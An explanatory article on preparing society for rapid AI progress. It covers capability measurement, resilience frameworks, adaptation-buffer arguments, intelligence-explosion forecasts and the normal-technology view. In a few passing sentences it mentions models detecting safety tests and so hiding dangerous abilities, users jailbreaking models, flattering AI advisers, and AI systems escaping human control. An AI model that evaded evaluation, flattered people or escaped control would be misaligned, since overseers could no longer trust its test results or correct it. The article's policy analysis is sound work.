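# Preparing society for rapid gains in AI capability, and whether the safeguards will be ready in time

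## What preparing for fast AI progress means

Preparing for fast AI progress means building protections against the harms of AI before the systems that could cause them are in general use. These protections include payment checks, vaccine stockpiles, unemployment insurance and new laws. Preparation has become pressing because AI developers now release more capable systems every few months, while a parliament may take years to pass a law and a health service may take as long to build up its supplies.

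The time available to prepare depends on two processes. Capability growth is the increase in what AI systems can do. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to ordinary users, firms, governments and attackers. The two can happen at different speeds. A company may keep a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) to itself for months, and an office may keep working the old way long after its staff could have bought access.

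*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a widely used measure of capability growth from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the model's chance of success on this curve is 50%. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do any two hours of office work, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly have answers that a computer can check.

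METR's earlier plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The models' judgement lagged, however, and METR's staff found none of the new AI tests they designed useful. The rate of growth is better established than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times, however, could shift the horizons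 by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Changing the AI system and changing society

The most direct way to prevent harm is to work on the AI system. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users ask and what the model answers, or restrict who may use it. Other people can prepare society for it. For example, a bank can add a check before large payments, and a hospital can keep backup copies of its records.

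The idea of treating societal adaptation to AI as a separate strategy goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. It compares this to climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others, such as flood defences, limit the damage from the warming that still happens.

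They give several reasons why work on the AI system will not be enough. Some developers leave safeguards out because safeguards can make a product worse. Users jailbreak models by finding wordings that get around their training. Models also leak. Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Training is also getting cheaper, so governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers, someday perhaps individual citizens. Training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing by one estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses, since a filter that stops a would-be terrorist from asking about viruses also stops a medical student.

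The case is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn a question into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, stresses that nobody can recall weights after release. A user can retrain the model to undo its refusals, and no company sees what that user then asks. A website can delete its copy, which deters casual misusers, but determined ones will find another. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can correct a fault for every user at once.

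Work on the model itself still helps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that removing dangerous material from the training data resists later tampering about ten times better than defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Even so, a second international group of researchers made societal resilience a separate branch of AI safety research in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), because growing numbers of misuse cases and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was insufficient.

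Bernardi and colleagues trace harm along a chain to find where society can intervene. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three links, through measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy, respectively. In their example, a criminal tries to get a company's secrets by spear phishing, which means sending a message tailored to trick one particular person.

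- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company can keep its staff's names and contact details out of public view, and the state can make punishment likely.
- Defence assumes that the criminal sends the messages anyway and tries to make them fail. Staff learn to recognise them, and opening a sensitive file requires a colleague's approval.
- Remedy assumes that the criminal got in, and limits the damage. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer of the stolen files cannot trust them.

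*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account of the same framework, uses road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept rising and cars were not getting slower. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all contributed. The precedent gives reason to hope that societies can adapt, but much less reason to hope that they can do so quickly, because cars had been in mass use for decades before deaths began to fall.

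### The adaptation buffer

How long society has to prepare depends on how quickly AI capabilities spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner (2025) notes that training the best model costs more each year, but matching a given level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wants to follow the frontier can therefore watch a few enormous computing centres. But if it wants to keep everyone from gaining a particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, it must watch a growing number of people with ever smaller machines. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny for the traces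 in the soil.

From this she concludes that a permanent effort to stop such abilities from spreading, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed, would fail and would damage freedom. She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability, when defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers lengthen this buffer by holding back open releases of new capabilities. Researchers extend it at the start by forecasting a capability before it arrives, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people make a biological weapon.

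Suppose a defence takes *D* months to build, a forecast gives *F* months' notice before the capability appears, and the buffer before attackers have it lasts another *B* months. If work starts at the forecast, the defence is ready in time only if *D* ≤ *F* + *B*. In a hypothetical case where a vaccine programme takes 24 months, the forecast gives 6 months' notice and the buffer lasts 12 months, attackers have the capability for 6 months before the public has a vaccine.

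Toner does not promise that the strategy will work. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several threats could also arrive together, amid economic and political turmoil, and she writes that in that case she does not "particularly like our chances". Her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

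### The four functions of resilience

Resilience is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues sort protective measures by these four functions. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe before it happens. Absorption keeps essential services running during it. Recovery restores normal life afterwards, and adaptation changes institutions so that the next shock does less damage. ("Adaptation" is narrower here than in Bernardi and colleagues' paper, where it covers everything a society does to limit harm once a capability has spread.)

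A wave of phone fraud with cloned voices illustrates the functions. Software can now imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. Sharon Brightwell, a retiree in Dover, Florida, heard what she took to be her daughter crying after a car accident. A man posing as the daughter's lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash as bail, and she gave it to a courier within the hour, according to SmarterArticles' *The Three-Second Theft* (2026). Cases like hers have become common enough that in April 2026 the FBI counted AI-enabled fraud as a separate category for the first time. The bureau has received more than 22,000 complaints that mention AI, according to Huffman's *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (2026).

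The simplest protection against a deepfaked call from a relative is to hang up and ring the relative back on a known number. This costs nothing, but a frightened person has to remember to do it. *AI deepfakes are now convincing enough to trick people easily* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than half of British scam victims had paid within 30 minutes, and that security experts no longer consider awareness sufficient protection.

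**Absorb.** While the wave of fraud lasts, banks have to keep honest payments moving and stop fraudulent ones. After a cloned-voice call cost the Italian bank Fideuram €95 million, CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026) listed the checks banks were adding for large transfers: call-backs, confirmation in an app, delays and a second approver. (CaraComp sells face-recognition software and stands to gain from alarm about deepfakes.) None of these checks would have covered Brightwell, who withdrew cash and whose caller had told her not to tell the bank what it was for. A waiting period on large cash withdrawals might have protected her, but it would also annoy many honest customers.

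**Recover.** Many fraud victims in the United States will not get their money back. *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) explains that federal rules protect customers whose money is stolen, but do not hold the bank liable when customers authorise a payment themselves, even if they were deceived. Insurance or a public compensation scheme could cover these losses.

**Adapt.** Lawmakers could close that gap permanently by making banks bear part of the loss, which would also give banks a reason to invest in delays and call-backs. Banks could stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list legal liability for people who produce or spread undisclosed synthetic content, but that does little against a caller the police cannot find.

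One measure often serves several functions, and a weakness in one area can undermine preparations in another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

The table lists the main safeguards for each threat. Most come from Bengio, Clare and colleagues. Toner suggested the stock of protective equipment, and the fraud measures come from the example above.

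| Threat | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Multi-factor login, early repair of software flaws, separated networks, offline backups |
| Engineered disease | Screening of DNA orders, early detection of outbreaks, stocks of vaccines and protective equipment |
| Persuasion and fake media | Media literacy teaching, disclosure and labelling of AI content, public corrections |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Call-backs, payment delays, second approvers, compensation for victims |
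| Rapid job loss | Monitoring of occupations at risk, unemployment insurance, retraining |
| Failures of AI systems in important roles | Human approval of decisions, outside audits, incident reporting, insurance |

### Untested measures and the evidence dilemma

Most of these measures have long been used outside AI, but little is known about how well they work against threats from AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. Their examples draw on precedents that did not involve AI. Quarantine, for instance, has a record against natural outbreaks, but that record cannot show how well it would work against a pathogen designed to spread.

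Some defensive work could also help attackers. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, and researchers cannot yet predict well how such tools will shift the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, called the offence-defence balance. Funding is also limited, because everyone shares the benefits of resilience and no single company has much reason to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offered up to £4 million in total for projects on safeguarding society, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has since pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience.

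Governments therefore have to decide with poor evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, in which governments either act before anyone understands a risk well or wait until action may come too late. Early action can entrench measures that do not work. For example, a school course on spotting fakes may run for years without anyone checking whether its pupils are harder to fool. Waiting is also risky, because the clearest evidence of a danger is often the harm it causes, and by then the capability may be in an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. Societies have been slow to act even with good evidence. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades after its dangers were widely known.

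Testing models before release should ease the dilemma by supplying evidence early. But these tests have become less reliable because models now more often detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. The consequences of a mistake also differ between measures. Offline backups protect a hospital against ordinary ransomware even if AI never makes attacks worse. A law written around one year's models, however, may be useless within two years and still be hard to repeal.

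For every safeguard in the table, we therefore still need to know whether it works against the harms that AI makes possible and whether it will be in place before the capability spreads.

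## The case for preparing before the capabilities arrive

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the fullest argument for building safeguards before a dangerous capability appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They claim that AI able to do researchers' work would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Societies would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions much faster than their institutions can manage.

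### How a century might fit into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows much faster because two trends multiply. First, the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Second, the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends allow the number of equally capable AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year, which is an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

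This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the research. But if AI contributes 1% as much as human researchers one year, at the same growth rate it will contribute 25% as much as they do the next year and more than six times as much as they do the year after. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match the whole human research effort within two decades, and possibly well within one.

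Adding researchers brings diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries run out and people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or nearly a doubling every year. Their conservative case assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing, but research effort still grows fivefold a year after AI matches humans, which makes it about ten million times larger after ten years.

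It also assumes that AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI systems that do AI research could start a feedback loop, but the loop would fade unless each doubling of research effort at least doubled software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an accelerating loop is about as likely as not.

The calculation is weakest on physical work. Drug trials take time however clever the researchers are, and laboratories need equipment and people. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. They add that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. But the 10,000-fold figure is an assumption, and they also let fast progress in mathematics and computer science make up for slow progress elsewhere, even though a century's progress in mathematics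 would create different problems from a century's progress in weapons.

### Why decisions would fall behind

Suppose change runs ten times faster and a law still takes three years to make. By the time the law is in force, the world has changed as much as it used to in thirty years. This is like a parliament starting to draft a law in 1990 and finishing in 2020, after the web, smartphones and social media had arrived. To face only three years' worth of change, the parliament would have to finish in less than four months. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis from the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

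MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same tenfold speed-up to the years after 1925. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

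AI could speed up some government work, such as drafting and analysis, but elections, public consultations and the time an official needs to understand a new subject are much harder to shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a century in which technology advanced as usual but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. Some are dangers, such as engineered pathogens or the loss of human control over AI. Others are opportunities, such as enough wealth to make everyone rich, or moral questions, such as whether some AI systems deserve legal rights. Many have little to do with how developers build AI. For example, lawyers already discuss who may mine an asteroid, and faster progress would only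 make the answer matter sooner.

Societies often learn by making mistakes and correcting them, but a few mistakes with advanced AI could be very hard to correct. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them. A dictator whose army and civil service were automated and designed to obey would not face that risk, and the regime could keep copying those systems for generations. The first country to exploit the resources of space might become too powerful for others to challenge. Two states could also use AI to enforce a treaty that neither could leave, even if both came to regret it.

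These examples are speculative, and most policies are easier to undo. A parliament that sets unemployment benefits too low can raise them the following year. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports early work on a fairly short list of problems, mostly about who holds power and who controls the most destructive weapons.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the only preparation worth doing now is work on making AI do what people intend. On this view, a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that does what people intend can solve the other problems, while one that does not will take over and make all other preparations useless.

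MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. Spending more on searching for new medicines without AI makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster. But a small group might seize control of a country with only moderately capable AI. Nobody could then ask a later, more capable AI to restore democracy, because the group would control that AI too.

Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because a country that has already won has no reason to sign. The United States and China could promise now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A cautious government would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, even though the average share is the same.

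Other solutions take years. Diplomats have to negotiate treaties, officials have to learn the subject, and voters can replace a bad leader only at the next election. Early work can also change the help AI later gives. Researchers can collect data early so that a useful system can be trained sooner, and developers can decide whether an AI adviser flatters a minister or points out mistakes.

From these cases MacAskill and Moorhouse derive a test. A problem needs work now if at least one of these conditions holds:

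1. The problem will arise before superintelligence can help with it.
2. An opportunity to solve it will close before then.
3. Work now would bring useful AI help sooner, give more people safe access to it, or make decision-makers more likely to use it.

Stocks of protective equipment meet the first condition, because somebody could release an engineered pathogen before AI can stop the outbreak. MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave nanotechnology until later, since they expect it to arrive late. The test depends on guessing the order in which capabilities will appear. If nanotechnology came early, a government that had followed their advice would be unprepared for it.

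### The preparations they recommend

Most of their recommendations aim to improve decisions in general:

- Build AI tools that check claims, make forecasts and advise officials, so that people already trust them when events speed up.
- Let civil servants use the best models. In 2025, American and British officials in sensitive posts could not easily use systems that were open to the public.
- Settle how AI should behave in rare but serious cases, such as a president's order that may breach the constitution.
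- Spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keep frontier models available to many parties.
- Raise government pay for technical experts, and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications.
- Organise machine learning researchers to refuse work that crosses agreed limits, while companies still need them.
- Start drafting rules for space resources and for AI systems that might be conscious.
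- Slow the period of fastest change, for example by requiring safety tests before release. (This overlaps with pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development.)

They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as the point when AI does half of the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise a series of modest advances might never prompt anyone to act. Measuring AI's share of the work would require care. Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) cites company figures according to which Claude was leading more than 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" work may not mean doing most of it, so a government could not use this figure to judge how close the trigger is.

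### Planning for the unknown, and the risk of bad early rules

Nobody in 1925 could have written a policy on nuclear weapons or social media, and many of the technologies of a compressed century would be just as hard to foresee. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede this, but argue that governments should favour measures that help with many different surprises, along with a few specific ones that seem useful in almost any future. For example, a ministry with good technical staff will cope better with an unforeseen weapon than one without. But such general measures are hard to evaluate, because a government can't check whether they will improve its decisions in a future crisis as easily as it can count vaccine doses.

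Early rules may also lock in mistakes. CFG warns that the EU's efforts may be premature and could commit its institutions to a path that does not match how AI develops. The AI Act will be difficult to amend, and it leaves out defence and disruption to the job market. CFG recommends preparing differently, with more technical experts in government, faster ways to revise rules, and forecasts specific enough to guide decisions.

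MacAskill and Moorhouse propose something similar for space. Rules could be temporary, or could take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. This protects against some errors but conflicts with one of their reasons for wanting early agreements, which is that such agreements last. They point out that the last major space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A promise to share power is useful only if the winner can't cancel it. Lawmakers would have to decide case by case whether they are more worried about making a bad rule permanent or about letting a good one be repealed.

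### Whether the speed will come

The most basic objection is that the acceleration may never happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress could stall and that AI could prove no more important than the personal computer. They compare preparation to home insurance, which costs little if the house never burns down and which nobody can buy after a fire starts. The comparison works only for measures that take few resources, so the likelihood of rapid progress still matters for the rest.

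The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a large panel's views from April and May. The panel estimated whether and when AI will outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a one in five chance by 2039.

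Expert panels have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI solved one in 2026, in 88 hours. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete tasks that take people 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But work in mathematics and programming is unusually easy to check, so forecasters who underestimated progress in those fields may still be right about law or management.

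Patel wrote in November that progress in mathematics had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, and he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He reasons that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI already does well. Companies want models that score better or cost less to train, and researchers can measure both without any new theory.

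One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part is choosing a measure that models can't game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests measures such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Wu's objection has some weight, because Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

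Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that there is too little evidence that AI could keep improving itself very far with a fixed stock of computers and data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it is more likely than not that AI could do this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also sees a substantial chance of superintelligence within a year.

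| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | Same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
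| Daniel Kokotajlo | Same | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows development |

### Measured acceleration in 2026

There is now some direct evidence that progress has sped up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They found that a combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, if a law took three years to make, AI would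 progress as much in that time as it would have in almost six years at the earlier pace.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

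Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Governments that rely on public releases may therefore notice a change of pace months late and lose some of the time they need to build defences.

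Business figures can mislead too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that revenue at frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so overall growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the revenue had increased.

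Faster AI development is also only the first step towards a century of progress in a decade. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu point out that the Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. They expect a similar transformation to need many changes besides very capable AI. If they are right, AI would spread slowly through the economy, giving governments more time.

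Preparation can make sense even if the odds of rapid change are fairly low. If they are one in five, a measure that helps only if rapid change happens is worth its cost when it would then prevent harm worth more than five times that cost. Better technical hiring could easily pass that threshold, since it is cheap and also helps a government in ordinary times. Expensive measures that are useless without an intelligence explosion need either higher odds or a much larger benefit. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the odds, but both think even the lower figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

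## The case that society can adapt as AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society would change slowly even if AI capabilities grew very fast. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. A "normal" technology in this sense can still have large effects, and Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers.

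*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* expects AI capabilities to keep growing, so one new model's performance, strong or weak, doesn't settle whether the normal-technology view is right. The guide finds it strange that some readers seemed to have come round to that view because GPT-5 disappointed them.

### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its social effects into stages. Narayanan's slides on the essay illustrate each one with an example from programming:

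1. Invention produces a new method or capability, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. In early adoption, people start using the product, for example to make simple apps.
4. In adaptation, people and organisations change how they work and live. Software might then become highly personalised.

Most benefits and harms come from using AI, so the stages after invention determine how fast society changes. Suppose inventing a method takes 2 years, turning it into products takes 3 years and reorganising industries around it takes 15 years. If AI made invention ten times faster, the whole process would take 18.2 years instead of 20.

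AI products take time to develop because mistakes in the real world can have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows driving in harder conditions, which yields better data. But this has taken more than two decades because developers could move to harder conditions only when it was safe. Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI system may have to learn the same kind of work separately in each one. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies will speed these up only so far.

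Test scores can hide these delays. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law. It is a poor measure of the ability to prepare a court filing, where good lawyers may disagree about strategy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for a slow last stage is electrification. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, they write that electric power brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners who installed electric power found that it did not make their factories much more efficient. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms had to discover these changes by experiment.

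Electrification required wires and new buildings, but a new AI model can reach millions of existing computers in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people still have to change their habits before an available tool makes much difference.

### Trying AI and reorganising work around it

Narayanan and Kapoor think Americans may have adopted generative AI more slowly than personal computers, after allowing for cost and hours of use. In 2024, 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But the AI figure ignores how many hours people use it, and a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did to buy.

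Software companies have gone further than other firms in adopting AI. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, said in April 2026 that AI generated 65% of its new code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Neither figure measures who decides what to build.

There is less evidence that firms are reorganising. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives. Only 2% had made large staff cuts because of AI they had put to use, while 21% had made them in anticipation of AI. Staff cuts are an imperfect measure, since a firm can reorganise without dismissing anyone.

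| Group and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2024 | 40% | People who had adopted generative AI, regardless of hours of use |
| Snap, April 2026 | 65% | New code generated by AI |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 80% | Code written by Claude that the company merged |
| Executives worldwide, published January 2026 | 2% | Those who had made large staff cuts because of AI already in use |

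Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of governments adopting AI too quickly and too slowly. New York City launched a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, apparently after too little testing. Governments lose public trust when they move too fast. Many people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because governments have been slow to offer such help, which leaves basic services to less accountable companies.

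Software is a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view because it has few regulatory barriers and AI is especially good at it. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI greatly shortens the building, but they expect the other two steps to resist automation however capable models become. In September, Narayanan wrote that AI now did nearly all the coding in many companies and teams. These teams released software moderately faster, but he saw no clear improvement for its users. This fits the comparison with electrification, but it would also fit the early stage of a much larger change.

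### Why they prefer resilience to restricting models

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model safe against misuse, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have. A criminal planning a phishing attack can ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive email, but a marketing department might make the same requests. The main defences should therefore be placed where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browser warnings and limits on what each employee's account can open. Training models to refuse still slows down casual attackers.

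They also oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Like Toner, they argue that falling costs would force governments to impose ever harsher controls. They add that restriction would leave more applications dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. If a model leaked anyway, a country that had relied on restriction would have few other defences.

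Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing decisions on the odds of rapid progress. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from records of past ones, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. They prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

They apply the same approach to AI systems that might act against their users' intentions. Protecting power grids and computer networks would limit the damage whether the attacker was a person or an AI system. They also expect organisations to give an AI system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. But a good record in minor decisions is weaker evidence if the system can detect when the stakes are low, and models already detect many safety tests.

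### The policies they recommend

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

- Protect the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets.
- Build the capacity to respond, through technical experts in government, transparency rules for developers and research on how attackers actually use AI.
- Build defences that help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
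- Spread AI and the power over it more widely, through competition, open-weight models and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The fourth group might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise pursuing those policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course may be impossible with open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

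They also want governments to remove obstacles to useful AI. In 2000, an American law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online commerce. Clear liability rules and better training could do the same for AI. They warn against labelling a whole field "high-risk". In insurance, for example, such a label could cover both software that decides claims and software that only reads scanned forms.

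Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to help reduce accidents. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and took the lead, while Cruise had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Social media companies did not face the same pressure, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than to trace a crash to a car. Many uses of AI will probably resemble social media, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect evidence early.

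### Attackers can skip the slow stages

A hospital that buys an AI system has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators, while a criminal can use the same model on the day it comes out. Such delays give workers time to adjust, but they do not slow attackers and may slow defenders, so harm could spread faster than the benefits or the protection.

*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), prompted the two to answer this objection. By their account, Thompson accepts their argument about jobs but thinks that cyber and biological risks, together with abilities that surprise even developers, justify extraordinary government action.

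In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip the slow stages. Their case on misuse rests instead on the offence-defence balance and on society's ability to build resilience. They point to fuzzers, programs that search for software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download fuzzers, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better and could fix the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan expect biological attackers to face obstacles too, because attackers still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA.

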